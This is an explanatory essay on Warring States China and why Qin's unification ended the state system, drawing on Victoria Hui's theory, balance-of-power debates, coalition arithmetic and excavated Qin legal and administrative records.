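# Warring States China and whether rivalry between states ends in a balance of power or in one empire

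## The state system of ancient China and the question it raises

The Warring States period came just before China's first empire. Seven large states and a dwindling number of small ones held the lands along the Yellow River and the Yangtze. No ruler above them could keep them in order, and they fought for more than two centuries. In 221 BCE Qin, the westernmost of the seven, finished conquering the other six, and its king proclaimed himself First Emperor.

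For most of the four centuries before that, the Chinese states had behaved much as European states did after 1495. Feudal ties dissolved, rulers built up armies and bureaucracies, trade grew, and alliances formed against states that seemed about to dominate. But Qin conquered the other Chinese states, while the Habsburgs and Napoleon both failed to master Europe, which remained a collection of separate states.

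*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), by Victoria Tin-bor Hui, a political scientist now at the University of Notre Dame, asked why ancient China and early modern Europe reached opposite outcomes through such similar processes of competition. *A Dynamic Theory of World Politics*, the first chapter of her book *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), starts from what she calls the "peculiar puzzle" that political scientists take checks and balances in Europe for granted, while specialists on China do the same with a universal empire there. Hui explains the different outcomes by the strategies and domestic reforms of the competing states.

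Prominent scholars have held each of these assumptions. Kenneth Waltz, who argued that competition among states tends to restore a balance of power, cited Warring States China as another system whose "substantive and stylistic characteristics are similar" to Europe's. Charles Tilly, the sociologist best known for arguing that war made the European state, wrote that empire was long China's normal condition and that Europe held the record for war among multiple states. Hui, in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, calls this the most Eurocentric and unhistorical statement Tilly ever made. Waltz's comparison fits events down to the fourth century BCE but leaves out the unification of China in 221 BCE. Much of the next two thousand years fits Tilly's remark, which overlooks the earlier centuries of competing states.

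Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. If one country or company pulls ahead, will its rivals copy what works and catch up, or will its lead grow until it dominates the rest? Whether the Chinese case helps to answer this depends on why Qin won and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### Anarchy, hegemony and empire

In the study of international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce rules on them. States under anarchy still sign treaties, trade and keep the peace for long stretches, but if one breaks its word, the others have no court or police to turn to.

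A great power is a state strong enough to affect the security of the whole system. Levy (1983), in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, assumes that states in every anarchic system are ranked by power, and that the few at the top largely determine how the system develops. Waltz's test, as Lawfare paraphrases it, is whether a state can defend itself and sustain that defence over time. That takes defensible territory, a large enough economy and population, and a government competent enough to manage them.

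The great-power category matters here mainly because it determines which wars scholars count. Levy studies great-power wars separately because he thinks small states' local quarrels would obscure the pattern. He notes that about 70 percent of the wars in an earlier catalogue by Quincy Wright involved at least one great power. Hui applies his rule to China, counting a war only if at least one great power took part. She acknowledges that a state drops out of the category after losing enough battles, as she judges Han and Wei did after 293 BCE, and that a later war between two such states goes uncounted. Her figures therefore understate how much the states Qin eventually conquered fought each other.

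Hegemony, which is easily confused with universal empire, is the dominance of one state over others that still exist as states. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, follow the political scientist Michael Doyle in defining it as effective control by one state over another's foreign policy. A state may therefore have hegemony over two neighbours or over nearly every other state. In a universal empire, one state has absorbed all its rivals and the state system has ended. Such an empire is universal only within that system. The Qin empire still had peoples beyond its frontiers, just as Rome had Parthia. Kaufman and colleagues place both conditions on the historian Adam Watson's scale, which runs from anarchy through hegemony and tighter forms of control to a single empire.

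China had several hegemonic states before it became an empire. Hui describes Chu as hegemonic in the seventh century BCE, and Wei and then Qi in the fourth. Each lost its dominance, and another state took the lead within the same system. After 221 BCE, no other states remained that could replace the dominant one.

A would-be hegemon can leave its allies and neutral states alone, but a state that aims at universal empire must eventually attack them too, as Hui points out in comparing Qin with Napoleonic France. The difficulty is therefore choosing the order in which to attack them.

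Hegemony differs from empire because a state can dominate others without conquering them. Kaufman and colleagues test whether systems tend towards balance or hegemony, and they class a system as hierarchical once a single state dominates most of it. A finding that balances often fail by that standard would count against Waltz's theory, but it would not show that state systems usually end in conquest.

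### From the Zhou kingdom to the seven states

The Zhou kings had ruled northern China since about 1046 BCE through lords to whom they granted land. In 771 BCE tribal forces overran the royal domain and killed the king, and the court moved east to Luoyang. The kings never recovered their military power, but they kept a ritual standing. As late as 403 BCE, three upstart rulers still wanted a Zhou king to confirm their titles. Qin ended the royal line in 256 BCE. For five centuries China had an authority above the states, but it could not enforce anything, which is why the system counts as anarchic.

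The Chinese word for China, *Zhongguo*, is older than the empire. It is now commonly translated as "Middle Kingdom", but in this period, as Hui explains, it meant "central states" (*zhong* is "central", *guo* is "state", and Chinese nouns do not mark the plural). Writers of the time used it for the states that shared Zhou customs, in contrast to peoples they considered uncivilized. In the fifth century BCE these were separate states with their own rulers, armies and borders. Reading the later, singular sense back into that time makes them look like one country that had temporarily split up.

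The first war to draw in most of the major states came in 656 BCE. Chu, the large southern power, had been attacking the small central state of Zheng, and Qi, in the east, mobilized a northern alliance to stop it. Jin soon took over leadership of the north and checked Chu in 632. The two camps then wore each other down until they made peace in 546. Neither kept its position for long. Wu, a newcomer to Chu's southeast, captured the Chu capital in 506, but its neighbour Yue conquered it in 473.

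In 453 BCE, three of Jin's ruling clans divided the state into Han, Wei and Zhao. Nearly all the main states of the final period now existed. Historians start the Warring States period anywhere from 479 to 403 BCE. Pines (2005), in *Biases and Their Sources*, uses 453, a useful starting point because it marks a change in the states themselves.

| State | Position | Year Qin conquered it (BCE) |
|---|---|---|
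| Han | Centre, south of Wei | 230 |
| Zhao | North-centre | 228 |
| Wei | Centre | 225 |
| Chu | South, along the Yangtze | 223 |
| Yan | Northeast, around modern Beijing | 222 |
| Qi | East, in modern Shandong | 221 |
| Qin | West, in the old Zhou heartland | – |

The three successors of Jin lay in the middle and were exposed on several sides. Qin, Chu, Qi and Yan lay on the edges, with fewer great-power neighbours and more room to expand outwards. Qin's route east ran through Han and Wei, and each had shrunk to the size of a single Qin prefecture by the time the last campaigns began.

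Other states besides Qin annexed their neighbors. Hundreds of small polities existed in the eighth century BCE, and the larger states had absorbed nearly all of them long before Qin looked dangerous. Annexations continued late in the period, when Zhao took Zhongshan in 296 BCE and Qi took Song in 286. When scholars say that a balance of power held in China for centuries, they mean a balance among the surviving states, and that balance gave little protection to minor states such as Song.

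Qin spent most of this history as a second-rank power on the defensive. It began thorough reforms in 356 BCE and, by Hui's estimate, did not match Qi, then the strongest state, until 288 BCE.

### Why the comparison begins in 656 BCE and 1495

Hui uses Levy's definition of an international system to set comparable start dates for the two places. The definition has three requirements: political power must be centralized within given territories, the states must be independent of any higher secular authority, and they must belong to an interdependent system of security relations, so that none can plan its defence without considering the others.

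In Europe, the last condition determines when the system began. Levy holds that the major European states came to form one interdependent system after France invaded Italy in late 1494 and its opponents signed the Treaty of Venice the following March. For China, many historians would begin in 770 BCE, when the Zhou court had lost control. Hui starts more than a century later because independence alone is not enough. She argues that, given the roads and messengers of the time, the states began to become aware of one another only from about 659 BCE, and that the war of 656 was the first that was more than local. While organizing his alliance, the ruler of Qi also began sending envoys and marking borders, which laid the groundwork for regular diplomacy.

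China and Europe match least well on centralization. Hui remarks in a note that this part of the definition overstates how centralized the European states were, since their kings relied heavily on mercenaries, lenders and the buyers of public office. China therefore fits the definition better than Europe does, although it was drawn up for Europe. This does not weaken Hui's argument, because the difference later becomes a large part of her explanation.

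The end dates are less alike. The Chinese system ended in 221 BCE because only one state was left. Hui ends the early modern European system in 1815, with Napoleon's defeat, but the European states went on competing afterwards, and Levy's own study of great-power war runs to 1975. By Hui's dates, the Chinese system lasted 435 years and the European one 320. In 336 BCE, 320 years after the Chinese system's starting date of 656 BCE, all seven states were still standing and Qin was still weaker than Qi. An observer who studied the system only up to that year would have reported a working balance of power.

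The system that began in Europe has lasted more than five centuries, longer than the Chinese one, and still has many members. But it has also spread over the whole world and taken in powers, such as the United States, that were not there at the start. Either way, the fact that a balance has held for three centuries is weak evidence that it will hold for a fourth.

### The sources and their numbers

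Almost everything written about these wars goes back to a few texts. The only surviving narrative history of the two and a half centuries before the Han dynasty is the *Shiji* ("Records of the Historian"), whose main author was Sima Qian (about 145 to 90 BCE). He wrote under the Han, who had replaced the Qin dynasty, ruled from its old heartland and kept many of its institutions. As Pines argues, a Han writer's attitude to Qin was a political litmus test. Sima Qian thought little of Qin's virtue and rated its armies below those of the states of Han, Wei and Zhao, so he explained its conquest by Heaven's help.

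Archaeology has shown that Sima Qian could be badly wrong about Qin. He portrayed it as remote and half-barbarian, but excavated tombs show that, through the Spring and Autumn period and into the Warring States, Qin nobles were buried with the ranked sets of bronze vessels that Zhou ritual prescribed, just as their peers in the east were. However, he based his account of Qin largely on Qin records that have since disappeared, and much of what he took from them survives nowhere else. This may bias the record, because Qin's wars were more likely to appear in those records than wars between two of its rivals. Any modern count of who attacked whom would then overrepresent Qin's wars.

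Other texts record what people said in the period, or what later writers thought they should have said. Pines's *A Speechless Monarch* describes the *Zuozhuan*, the *Guoyu* and the *Zhanguo ce* ("Stratagems of the Warring States") as collections of speeches. The *Zhanguo ce* is the main source for the clever envoys who argue kings into and out of alliances. Its compilers worked after the events and shaped them as literature, so its speeches are decent evidence of how people reasoned about alliances but poor evidence that a particular envoy changed a king's mind.

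Excavated and newly recovered documents offer a partial check. Legal and administrative texts from Qin are the most useful, because officials wrote them for their work rather than for posterity. Narrative finds are rarer. A review of Pines's *Zhou History Unearthed* (2020) describes one, the *Xinian*, a short history on bamboo strips that Tsinghua University acquired on the Hong Kong antiques market in 2008. It covers the period from the Zhou conquest to the early fourth century BCE, so it ends before Qin's rise.

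Troop and casualty figures deserve the least trust. A passage on the military-history site Weapons and Warfare lists Qin's reported killings battle by battle, including 450,000 Zhao soldiers in 260 BCE, of whom Qin supposedly buried 400,000 alive at Changping. It also cites the historian Mark Edward Lewis, who doubts these counts because Qin used them to award military honours, which gave commanders an incentive to inflate them. Archaeologists have confirmed a great battle at Changping but have found no mass burial near the reported scale. Opinion is still divided, and the historian Cho-yun Hsu considers the number "not necessarily incredible".

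Hui cites an estimate of about 20 million people for all the Warring States together. If Zhao had a seventh of them, losing 450,000 soldiers in a single campaign would have removed about one in six of its people and nearly a third of its males. Zhao was probably not an average state and the population estimate is uncertain, so this does not refute the figure of 450,000, but believing it would take a good deal of evidence.

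Reported army sizes can also be checked against supply. Loginov (2025), in *The Size of Armies in Ancient and Medieval China*, proposes calculating the largest force that an army's logistics could have fed and moved, and rejecting reports that exceed it. He traces a tradition of deliberately overstating troop numbers from the Qin dynasty onwards and relies mainly on documents from more than a thousand years later, so his method has not yet been tested on the wars before 221 BCE. Until it is, the sequence of wars and the names of the winners are a safer basis for argument than the size of the armies.

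## Why rivalry might sustain itself or end in conquest

Kenneth Waltz set out the case for lasting rivalry in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever the order is anarchic and the states in it want to survive, whether or not their rulers want a balance or even understand what one is.

According to balance-of-power theory, each state has to provide for its own security because no higher authority protects it. States that do this badly lose battles, territory and influence, and some disappear. Rulers can see whose armies win, and those who want to survive copy what works, so no state keeps an advantage in methods for long. If one state still pulls ahead, it becomes the main danger to the others, which then have good reason to combine against it. Waltz expected second-rank states to "flock" to the weaker side, provided that side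 could become strong enough to protect them.

In *War and Change in World Politics*, the political scientist Robert Gilpin (1981) compares a system of rival states to a market. Buyers and sellers create a market by trading, but none of them can set the price. Similarly, states make up the international system, but none of them controls the pressures it creates. A king who wants only conquest may end up helping to maintain a balance of power, because his neighbours arm and ally against him.

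If copying and coalitions both work, the result is a selection equilibrium, a lasting rivalry in which competition keeps pressing each state to copy what works, even as particular states rise and decline. Waltz wrote that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another". He expected this "where political entities of whatever sort compete freely", so he could cite the Warring States as a parallel to Europe.

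But selection alone would not preserve the competing states. In a market, new firms replace bankrupt ones, whereas a state that conquers another keeps its land and people, leaving one fewer rival. New states sometimes appear, as Han, Wei and Zhao did when Jin broke up, but otherwise the number can only fall. Waltz's equilibrium therefore depends on states copying one another and forming alliances fast enough to stop the winners from accumulating the losers' land and people.

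### Why conquest gets harder with size and distance

Gilpin adds an obstacle that does not require a coalition. Borrowing from economics, he argues that a state expands until the cost of the next gain exceeds the benefit. As it grows, it has longer supply lines to protect, more land to garrison and more unwilling subjects to control, so new territory eventually takes more resources to hold than it provides.

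In the early 1960s, the economist Kenneth Boulding described the effect of distance with a simple model he called the "loss-of-strength gradient". A state is strongest at home and grows weaker the farther it sends its forces. If a state has strength *a* at home and its army loses *c* for each unit of distance, it can overpower a rival at distance *D* on the rival's own ground only if *a* − *cD* is greater than the rival's home strength, *b*. For example, a state with a strength of 10 that loses 1 on each day of a five-day march arrives with 5, so it cannot beat a rival that has 7 at home.

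Scholars still use the gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examines the unsettled question of whether equal or unequal power is more likely to set off military disputes. It argues that scholars who overlook the gradient misjudge two states' relative strength.

Neither Gilpin's costs nor Boulding's gradient sets a fixed limit. If the attacker in the example first seizes land along the route and stores grain there, it may lose only half as much on the march, arrive with 7.5 and win. Gilpin expected a state to start expanding again when it became stronger or the cost of expansion fell. He explained in a footnote that by a "law" he meant a general tendency, which other developments may counteract. He attributed Qin's unification of China to advances in offence over defence. China is therefore less of a problem for Gilpin's theory than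 for Waltz's, although Hui rejects his explanation of the unification.

### Hui's two logics

Hui accepts that coalitions and rising costs both hold conquerors back, and she calls the two together the "logic of balancing". But she argues that realists, who explain world politics by the competition for power, have studied these obstacles and neglected how a conqueror can counter them. She calls these countermeasures the "logic of domination", which consists of divide-and-conquer strategies, ruthless stratagems and self-strengthening reforms.

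A leading state can use divide and conquer against a coalition of its rivals. Hui points out that Waltz's own definition of balancing by alliance includes moves to "weaken and shrink" an opposing one, and the leading state can make such moves as well as the defenders. It can offer peace to one rival while attacking another, and so avoid fighting them all at once. In the Warring States period, the alliance of weaker states against Qin was called *hezong*, and Qin's policy of splitting it through separate deals with its members was called *lianheng*.

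Stratagems, by which Hui means deceit, bribery and brutality, make such deals easier to strike and help states win wars with fewer losses. She quotes the *Sunzi*, the Chinese military classic better known as *The Art of War*, which advises tempting an enemy who seeks gain and ranks victory without combat above victory in battle. On brutality, she cites Machiavelli, who warned that people will avenge a minor injury but cannot avenge a crippling one. Likewise, a state that has just lost most of its soldiers cannot join the next coalition. In a 2007 review of Hui's book, the political scientist Abdulkader Sinno objects that she relies too heavily and too uncritically on these classics to explain what rulers had in mind. His objection is fair, because the books are good evidence of what advisers recommended but not of why a particular king acted as he did.

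Hui considers self-strengthening reforms the most important of the three because they help against both obstacles. A government that can register, tax and conscript its own people can raise larger armies and supply them farther from home. It can also govern the land it takes and use soldiers and taxes from there in its next conquest. And because it needs fewer allies, it has to share less after a victory and loses less if an ally deserts.

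Hui disagrees with Waltz mainly about feedback, and here she draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis. Under negative feedback, a change sets off forces that reverse it, as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. A coalition against the leading state has this effect. Under positive feedback, a change leads to more change in the same direction. Conquest brings in land and labour for further conquest, and frightened neighbours side with the winner, which makes it stronger still. Waltz assumes that negative feedback is the rule, while Hui holds that both kinds operate in any system and that the strategies of the states on each side help determine which prevails.

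States that want to survive may still fail to combine against the one most likely to destroy them, because they face a collective-action problem. If a coalition stops the leader, every threatened state benefits, including those that stayed at home, but only the coalition's members have to fight. Each ruler would therefore prefer to leave the war to the others. Hui lists the alternatives to joining a coalition: a ruler can keep away from the victim, declare neutrality, leave the fighting to others (buck-passing), appease the leader, submit to it, or join it (bandwagoning). Any of these may look safest to a ruler trying to survive until next year. Rulers may also want a weak neighbour's land more than they fear the leader, and Qin's rivals went on attacking one another almost to the end.

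### How large a coalition has to be

Some simple arithmetic, which is not Hui's, illustrates how hard it is for a coalition to match the leader. Let *s* be the leader's share of all the strength in the system, and *p* the fraction of the other states' strength that joins the coalition. The coalition's share is then *p*(1 − *s*), so it matches the leader when *p* is at least *s*/(1 − *s*). If distance cuts the leader's strength to 70 percent of its full value, the coalition needs only 70 percent as much strength to match it.

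| Leader's share of all strength | Fraction of the others' strength that must join | The same, if distance cuts the leader to 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 23% |
| 40% | 67% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% | 70% |
| 55% | more than they have | 86% |

The fraction of the rest that must join the coalition rises faster than the leader's share. When the leader's share rises from 25 to 30 percent, that fraction rises from 33 to 43 percent. When the leader's share rises from 45 to 50 percent, the fraction rises from 82 to 100 percent, almost twice the increase for the same gain.

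If the leader faces six rivals of equal strength and holds 25 percent of the states' combined strength, any two rivals can match it, so each can reasonably hope that two others will. At 40 percent, it takes four. At 50 percent, it takes all six. Each rival can then see that the coalition needs it, but any one can also break the coalition by leaving, so the leader has to buy off only one. States therefore have the most reason to leave the fighting to others while the leader is still easy to stop.

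Bandwagoning weakens a balancing coalition more than neutrality does, because it also adds strength to the leader. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of the total strength and six rivals have 10 percent each. If two rivals stay neutral, the other four can still match the leader. If those two join the leader instead, it has 60 percent against 40.

The last column of the table slightly overstates how well the coalition would do. Its members may have to cross each other's territory to help whichever of them is under attack, and they may quarrel over who commands. If they lose 30 percent of their strength in this way, they no longer benefit from distance.

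Hui makes a similar calculation for Qin. By the end of its war with Zhao in 257 BCE, Qin occupied about half of the territory in the system, and she concludes that the other six states together could no longer match it. However, territory is only a rough measure of strength, and she warns that such calculations do not make the outcome inevitable. Ten years later, an alliance under a single commander still defeated Qin. The calculation shows how large a coalition would have been enough on paper, but not whether it would form, hold together and fight well.

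### Two ways of becoming stronger

Besides making alliances, a threatened state can build up its own strength. Waltz calls this "internal balancing", which includes increasing military strength and economic capability and developing clever strategies. Hui objects to the term because it presumes a defensive purpose. A king can also use an army he raised for protection to attack his neighbours, and they cannot be sure which he intends. If she is right, copying the leading state narrows that state's advantage, as Waltz argued, but also increases the number of states able to conquer others.

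She also distinguishes between two ways of building up strength, comparing them for armies, revenue and officials. To get a standing army, a ruler can conscript his own subjects or pay military entrepreneurs to recruit and supply mercenaries under contract. To get revenue, he can impose direct and indirect taxes and promote production, or he can sell the right to collect ordinary taxes to tax farmers, who keep what they collect, and borrow whatever more a war requires. To staff the government, he can replace nobles with officials of proven ability or sell the posts. Hui puts officials under Waltz's heading of "clever strategies" because she thinks good ideas are more likely to be adopted where officials are chosen on merit.

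She classes conscription, direct taxation and appointment by merit as self-strengthening reforms because the ruler obtains what he needs through his own administration. She classes mercenaries, tax farming, loans and the sale of offices as self-weakening expedients because he depends on people who already hold the soldiers or the money. The expedients produce an army sooner but create problems for the ruler later. Mercenaries are expensive and hard to discipline, and their commanders keep some control over the war. Lenders want a claim on future taxes, and men who buy offices usually want to recover their money.

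Hui explains why a ruler would still choose them by drawing on the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas, who observed that efficient institutions yield high returns in the long run but cost more to set up. A king whose enemies are already marching cannot wait for his officials to register every household.

This is a serious difficulty for Waltz, whose argument relies on states copying what works. Competition forces a ruler to respond, but it does not determine how, and rulers can imitate a bad method as readily as a good one. Hui believes rulers copied bad methods in early modern Europe, where expedients spread from France to its rivals. States may also try to copy a good method too late. Hui cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who noted that people in trouble have the strongest motive to innovate and the least capacity to do so. A state that has lost half its land and much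 of its army needs reform more than its conqueror, but has fewer resources to carry it out.

### Testing the two theories

Waltz's theory is the easier one to test against China. Both of his conditions held, since the states were under anarchy and wanted to survive, yet nobody restored the balance after Qin upset it. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz grants that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it contemplated have changed. But in China the conditions changed only when Qin completed its conquests, after the balance had already failed. His defenders can reasonably say that he described a tendency, which may sometimes fail. That defense weakens the theory, however, because a tendency that can fail permanently does not guarantee that the next balance will hold.

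Scholars dispute even the European record on which they built the theory. In an exchange of letters with the historian Paul Schroeder, the political scientist Colin Elman credited him with evidence that states on the whole do not balance and that balances do not generally form (Elman and Schroeder 1995). Elman considered this inconsistent with one of Waltz's predictions.

Hui's theory has the opposite problem. She says nobody can predict whether a given system will end in a balance of power or an empire. If the theory is compatible with either outcome, it is not obvious what would count against it.

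Castro, in *The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power*, a review of Hui's book, suspects that her argument is circular because it explains a state's dominance by its self-strengthening, then treats that dominance as proof that it strengthened itself. Historians can usually avoid this problem, since they can find out whether soldiers were conscripts or mercenaries, and whether officials or contractors collected the taxes, without knowing who won the war. Borderline cases are harder. Hui lists loans among the expedients but counts Britain's system of public credit as self-strengthening, because the government used its own administration to borrow from the general population. The distinction makes sense, but she might not have drawn it if Britain had lost to Napoleon.

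Castro also argues that Hui forgets that power is relative. If every state in a system reforms, the gains should cancel out, and strong states should find it no easier to conquer strong neighbours than weak states would to conquer weak ones. He adds that a system of weak states might even be more open to conquest. Qin's reforms went further than its rivals' did, which answers part of this objection. Sinno reads Hui as arguing that empires expand when one state improves its administration and the others fail to keep pace, while a balance prevails if all of them rely on expedients or all of them centralize together. On this reading, the gap between Qin and its rivals explains more of the outcome than the general spread of reform across China.

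Still, equal gains do not always cancel out. In the earlier example of Boulding's gradient, a state with a strength of 10 lost 5 on the march and could not beat a rival with 7. If both states double their strength and the attacker still loses 5, it arrives with 15 against 14 and wins. If it instead loses half its strength on the march, it arrives with 10 and fails as before. So reform by every state can favour conquest, depending on how distance weakens an army. Hui thinks it did so in China partly because a conqueror can take over a working bureaucracy whole, whereas a feudal lordship rests on personal loyalties that the conqueror has to win again.

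Castro's remark about the Swiss cantons is harder to answer, because they could not have conquered Europe however thoroughly they reformed. A state's strength depends on its population and resources as well as on how much of them its government can mobilize, and Hui's theory is mostly about mobilization. Conquest also adds people and resources, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Castro's example is Revolutionary and Napoleonic France, whose reforms and victories came close together. Qin is a better case for Hui here, because its reforms began decades before it drew level with Qi.

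Sinno worries that geography, military innovation, revolution and the intelligence of particular leaders explain much of what happens in Hui's narrative but are not part of her theory. This makes it harder to apply the theory to another system and predict the result. He thinks she partly makes up for this by closely tracing how one event led to the next.

Hui says she is describing mechanisms, not laws. She takes the distinction from Elster, who defines a mechanism as a causal chain that occurs in many settings but does not allow universal prediction. In one of his examples, some children of alcoholics drink heavily themselves, while others never drink because of what they saw at home, and nobody can predict how a particular child will respond. Likewise, other states may form a coalition against a rising state or side with it.

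This is a good answer, but if a different outcome elsewhere cannot refute Hui, her explanation of Qin has to be tested on the steps that led to the outcome. It would be weaker if Qin had won as often before its reforms as after them, or if its rivals had reformed just as thoroughly and lost anyway. If Qin had regularly beaten large, united coalitions by force, dividing its enemies would have mattered little.

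Castro suggests two cases from other systems: Macedonia under Philip II, which may have achieved domination without self-strengthening, and the United States, which strengthened itself without annexing the rest of the Western Hemisphere. Neither seems decisive. Philip built a standing army from his own subjects, which looks a lot like one of Hui's reforms. The American case would refute only the claim that reforms are enough to produce an empire, but Hui also requires a state that sets out to conquer and the strategies to succeed. A clearer counterexample would be a state that absorbed a whole system of rivals with mercenaries and borrowed money. In China, much depends on what Qin's government did after 356 BCE and how far the other six states were doing the same.

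## What texts and excavated records show of Qin's reforms

Shang Yang (died 338 BCE), who shaped Qin's reforms, belonged to the ruling house of a tiny eastern state. He looked for a post in Wei, the leading power at the time, without success. He then moved west to Qin, where the new ruler, Duke Xiao (reigned 361–338 BCE), had invited foreigners to propose ways to restore the state's strength. Shang Yang won the duke over in 359 and, from 356 onwards, introduced two rounds of reform as chief minister. Soon after the duke died, the court accused Shang Yang of plotting rebellion and executed him, but it kept the reforms.

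Qin's reforms affected almost everything, including criminal law, taxes, land, weights and measures, and local government. In *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*, Pines (2024) thinks it very likely that some of the measures began before Shang Yang arrived and that many matured only after his death. "Shang Yang's reforms" is therefore shorthand for the work of several generations.

### How the parts fitted together

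Qin's rulers wanted grain and soldiers. Officials registered each household and placed it in a group of five, whose members had to report one another's crimes or share the punishment. The state took direct control of large areas of land, divided them into strips of a standard width and granted plots to registered men, who owed taxes, labour on public works and military service in return. Men who fought well rose through a series of ranks. Lawbreakers faced fines, hard labour, mutilation or death. Appointed officials ran this system through commanderies, counties, districts and villages (Hui calls the commanderies prefectures and the districts townships).

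These measures depended on one another. Before the reforms, Qin's nobles could apparently shield their dependants from levies and conscription, so an order to call up every man would have missed many. Registers let the government count these dependants and deal with them directly. Plots of land gave families a reason to stay where officials could find them. The land also gave the government grain to tax, which fed armies and labour gangs.

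The ranks gave men a motive to fight. Qin eventually had twenty, open to most men whatever their birth. As Pines describes them, a man could earn any of the lowest eight by feats in battle, above all by cutting off an enemy soldier's head, or buy one with grain if he was rich. Each rank brought privileges such as more land, slaves to help work it and the right to pay to avoid certain punishments. Successful rank holders could also move into posts in the army or the administration.

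Pines argues that the system of ranks worked only if nobody could find an easier way to rise. A young man who could grow rich by trading, or win office by studying old books, had little reason to risk his life for a rank. He thinks this explains why the reformers attacked merchants, artisans and travelling scholars so fiercely.

Hui describes the land grants as a bargain between rulers and peasants, made because rulers needed people who would fight and die for them. She adds a second bargain, legal protection, since several states published codes meant to bind rulers as well as subjects. The bargain was very unequal, and no source records what the peasants thought of it. But Lander (2022), in *Making Use of the Land*, thinks that attacking aristocratic privilege while rewarding merit was probably popular with at least part of the population.

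The sale of ranks fits Hui's theory less well. She counts the sale of public offices among the self-weakening expedients, and although a Qin rank was not an office, it could lead to one. Qin's programme was probably closer to her model of self-strengthening than that of any sixteenth-century European government, but it did not fit the model completely.

### The *Book of Lord Shang* and the *Shiji*

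Until recently, nearly everything historians said about these reforms came from two books. One is the *Shiji*, in which Sima Qian wrote a biography of Shang Yang about two and a half centuries after the events. Pines finds literary embellishment and later legend in the biography but trusts its bare outline of Shang Yang's career. Newly discovered documents support some of its details.

The *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of policy arguments that carries Shang Yang's name, is closer in time. He cannot have written all of it, because chapter 15 contains information from almost eighty years after his death. In the first half of the twentieth century, many scholars concluded from such passages that the whole book was inauthentic, and few studied it closely. Pines prefers Zheng Liangshu's 1989 view that Shang Yang began the book and his followers added to it for more than a century. Pines sees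 no point in guessing which chapters are Shang Yang's own, but he concludes that most of the datable chapters come from Shang Yang's lifetime or the generation after it. Seven chapters use a form of "I" that a minister used when addressing his ruler, so they may have started as memoranda to the Qin court.

If Pines is right, the reformers wrote much of the book to defend their more controversial policies, so it is a better guide to how they argued than to what Qin did. One early chapter makes twenty proposals for pushing people into farming, all by making other ways of life worse. In practice, Qin also handed out iron tools and draft animals, dug irrigation works and gave ranks to settlers on new land. The book calls for the same punishment for ministers and commoners, but Qin's law let rank holders buy their way out of some penalties. It also treats artisans as parasites, though they contributed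 a great deal to Qin's economy.

### Laws from Shuihudi and office files from Liye

In 1975 archaeologists excavated a tomb at Shuihudi, in Hubei province, and found legal texts on bamboo slips from around the time of unification. Hubei Provincial Museum's *Qin Bamboo Slips Excavated in Shuihudi, Yunmeng* (2026) describes them as the first systematic discovery of Qin's legal codes, covering farming, markets, labour service and the duties of officials.

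Many of these rules allowed the state to supervise its own officials. Local officials had to report promptly on both good and damaged crops. Hubei Provincial Museum's *XiaoLü (Statute on Checking), Shuihudi Qin Manuscripts* (2026) presents sixty slips that explain how to verify the accounts of county and central offices. *Statutes on Corvée Labor in the Yuelu Academy Qin Dynasty Bamboo Slip* quotes another rule, which punished anyone who estimated the labour needed for a project without investigating properly. The government conscripted workers by the thousand, and it evidently wanted to avoid calling up more than it needed.

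The best evidence of what Qin officials did, rather than what the laws required of them, comes from Liye, in Hunan province, where archaeologists excavated a small Qin county town in 2002. According to Zheng (2024), they found more than 38,000 wooden slips and tablets there, mostly in a disused well, including the earliest surviving household registers in China. The slips and tablets are the working files of Qianling County, on land Qin had recently conquered, and date from about 222 to 208 BCE.

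Lander reports that the county's Bureau of Households kept registers of household members, conscript labour, taxes, debt pledges and field boundaries, while other bureaus listed boats, tools, fines, livestock, lacquer and chestnut orchards. The clerks also made registers of their registers. One inspector's list for the Bureau of Granaries includes geese, the offspring of pigs and dogs, labourers who had died or escaped, and those labourers' children.

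A letter from 215 BCE, translated in full in *The Basic Unit of an Empire* (Wang 2021), shows how far down this control went. The bailiff of Qiling District wrote to the county that the posts of village head and courier were vacant and proposed two local men to fill them. A convict woman delivered the letter at daybreak three days later, and the county's deputy magistrate refused the request the same day. He replied that Qiling's 27 households already had a village head and asked which statute or ordinance would justify appointing another. The county's military commandant, who controlled such appointments, had already made both men couriers.

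Yates (2014), in *The Qin Slips and Boards From Well No. 1, Liye, Hunan*, concludes from this exchange that the Qin state penetrated further down into the population than historians had realized. A Qin statute also covered the deputy magistrate's question. It allowed a head and an elder to any village of thirty households or more, while a smaller village had to share them with a neighbouring one or, if that was inconvenient, have only a head. The statute comes from the Yuelu slips, which were looted, so their exact findspot is unknown. However, it agrees with a letter from a controlled excavation, which is a good reason to trust it.

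### One household in the system

We can work out from the laws and registers how officials would have treated a family, though no surviving file follows a single one from registration to reward. Suppose a farmer without rank lives with his wife, a grown son and a younger child in a village like Qiling's. Some of the rules below come from early Han statutes, which the new dynasty probably adopted from Qin.

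The district office keeps the original register of the household, and the county keeps a copy. The entry begins with the farmer's status, rank and name, then lists the grown son, the wife and the child, and notes whose child it is. Every month the village head reports births, deaths, arrivals, departures and runaways. In the eighth month of each year, district and county officials check the registers together. If the family moves, officials must send its register on. Those who delay it for ten days pay a fine of four *liang* of gold, about 62 grams, and the village head is equally guilty if he fails to report the delay.

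Qin promised even a household without rank about eleven acres. In exchange, the family handed over grain, hay and straw, paid a household tax and supplied labour. Wang finds that the government also encouraged grown sons to set up their own households, because more households meant more taxes and labour. A farmer's elder son might therefore soon have his own register entry and plot.

When the army called up a son, he joined a squad of five whose members were responsible for one another, much as his neighbours were at home. In the *Book of Lord Shang*, families send their men off with the warning that if they break military law, the family will die too. This is how a reformer wanted people to talk, but collective punishment was a real part of Qin's law, and a son who thought of deserting had to consider what might happen to his parents.

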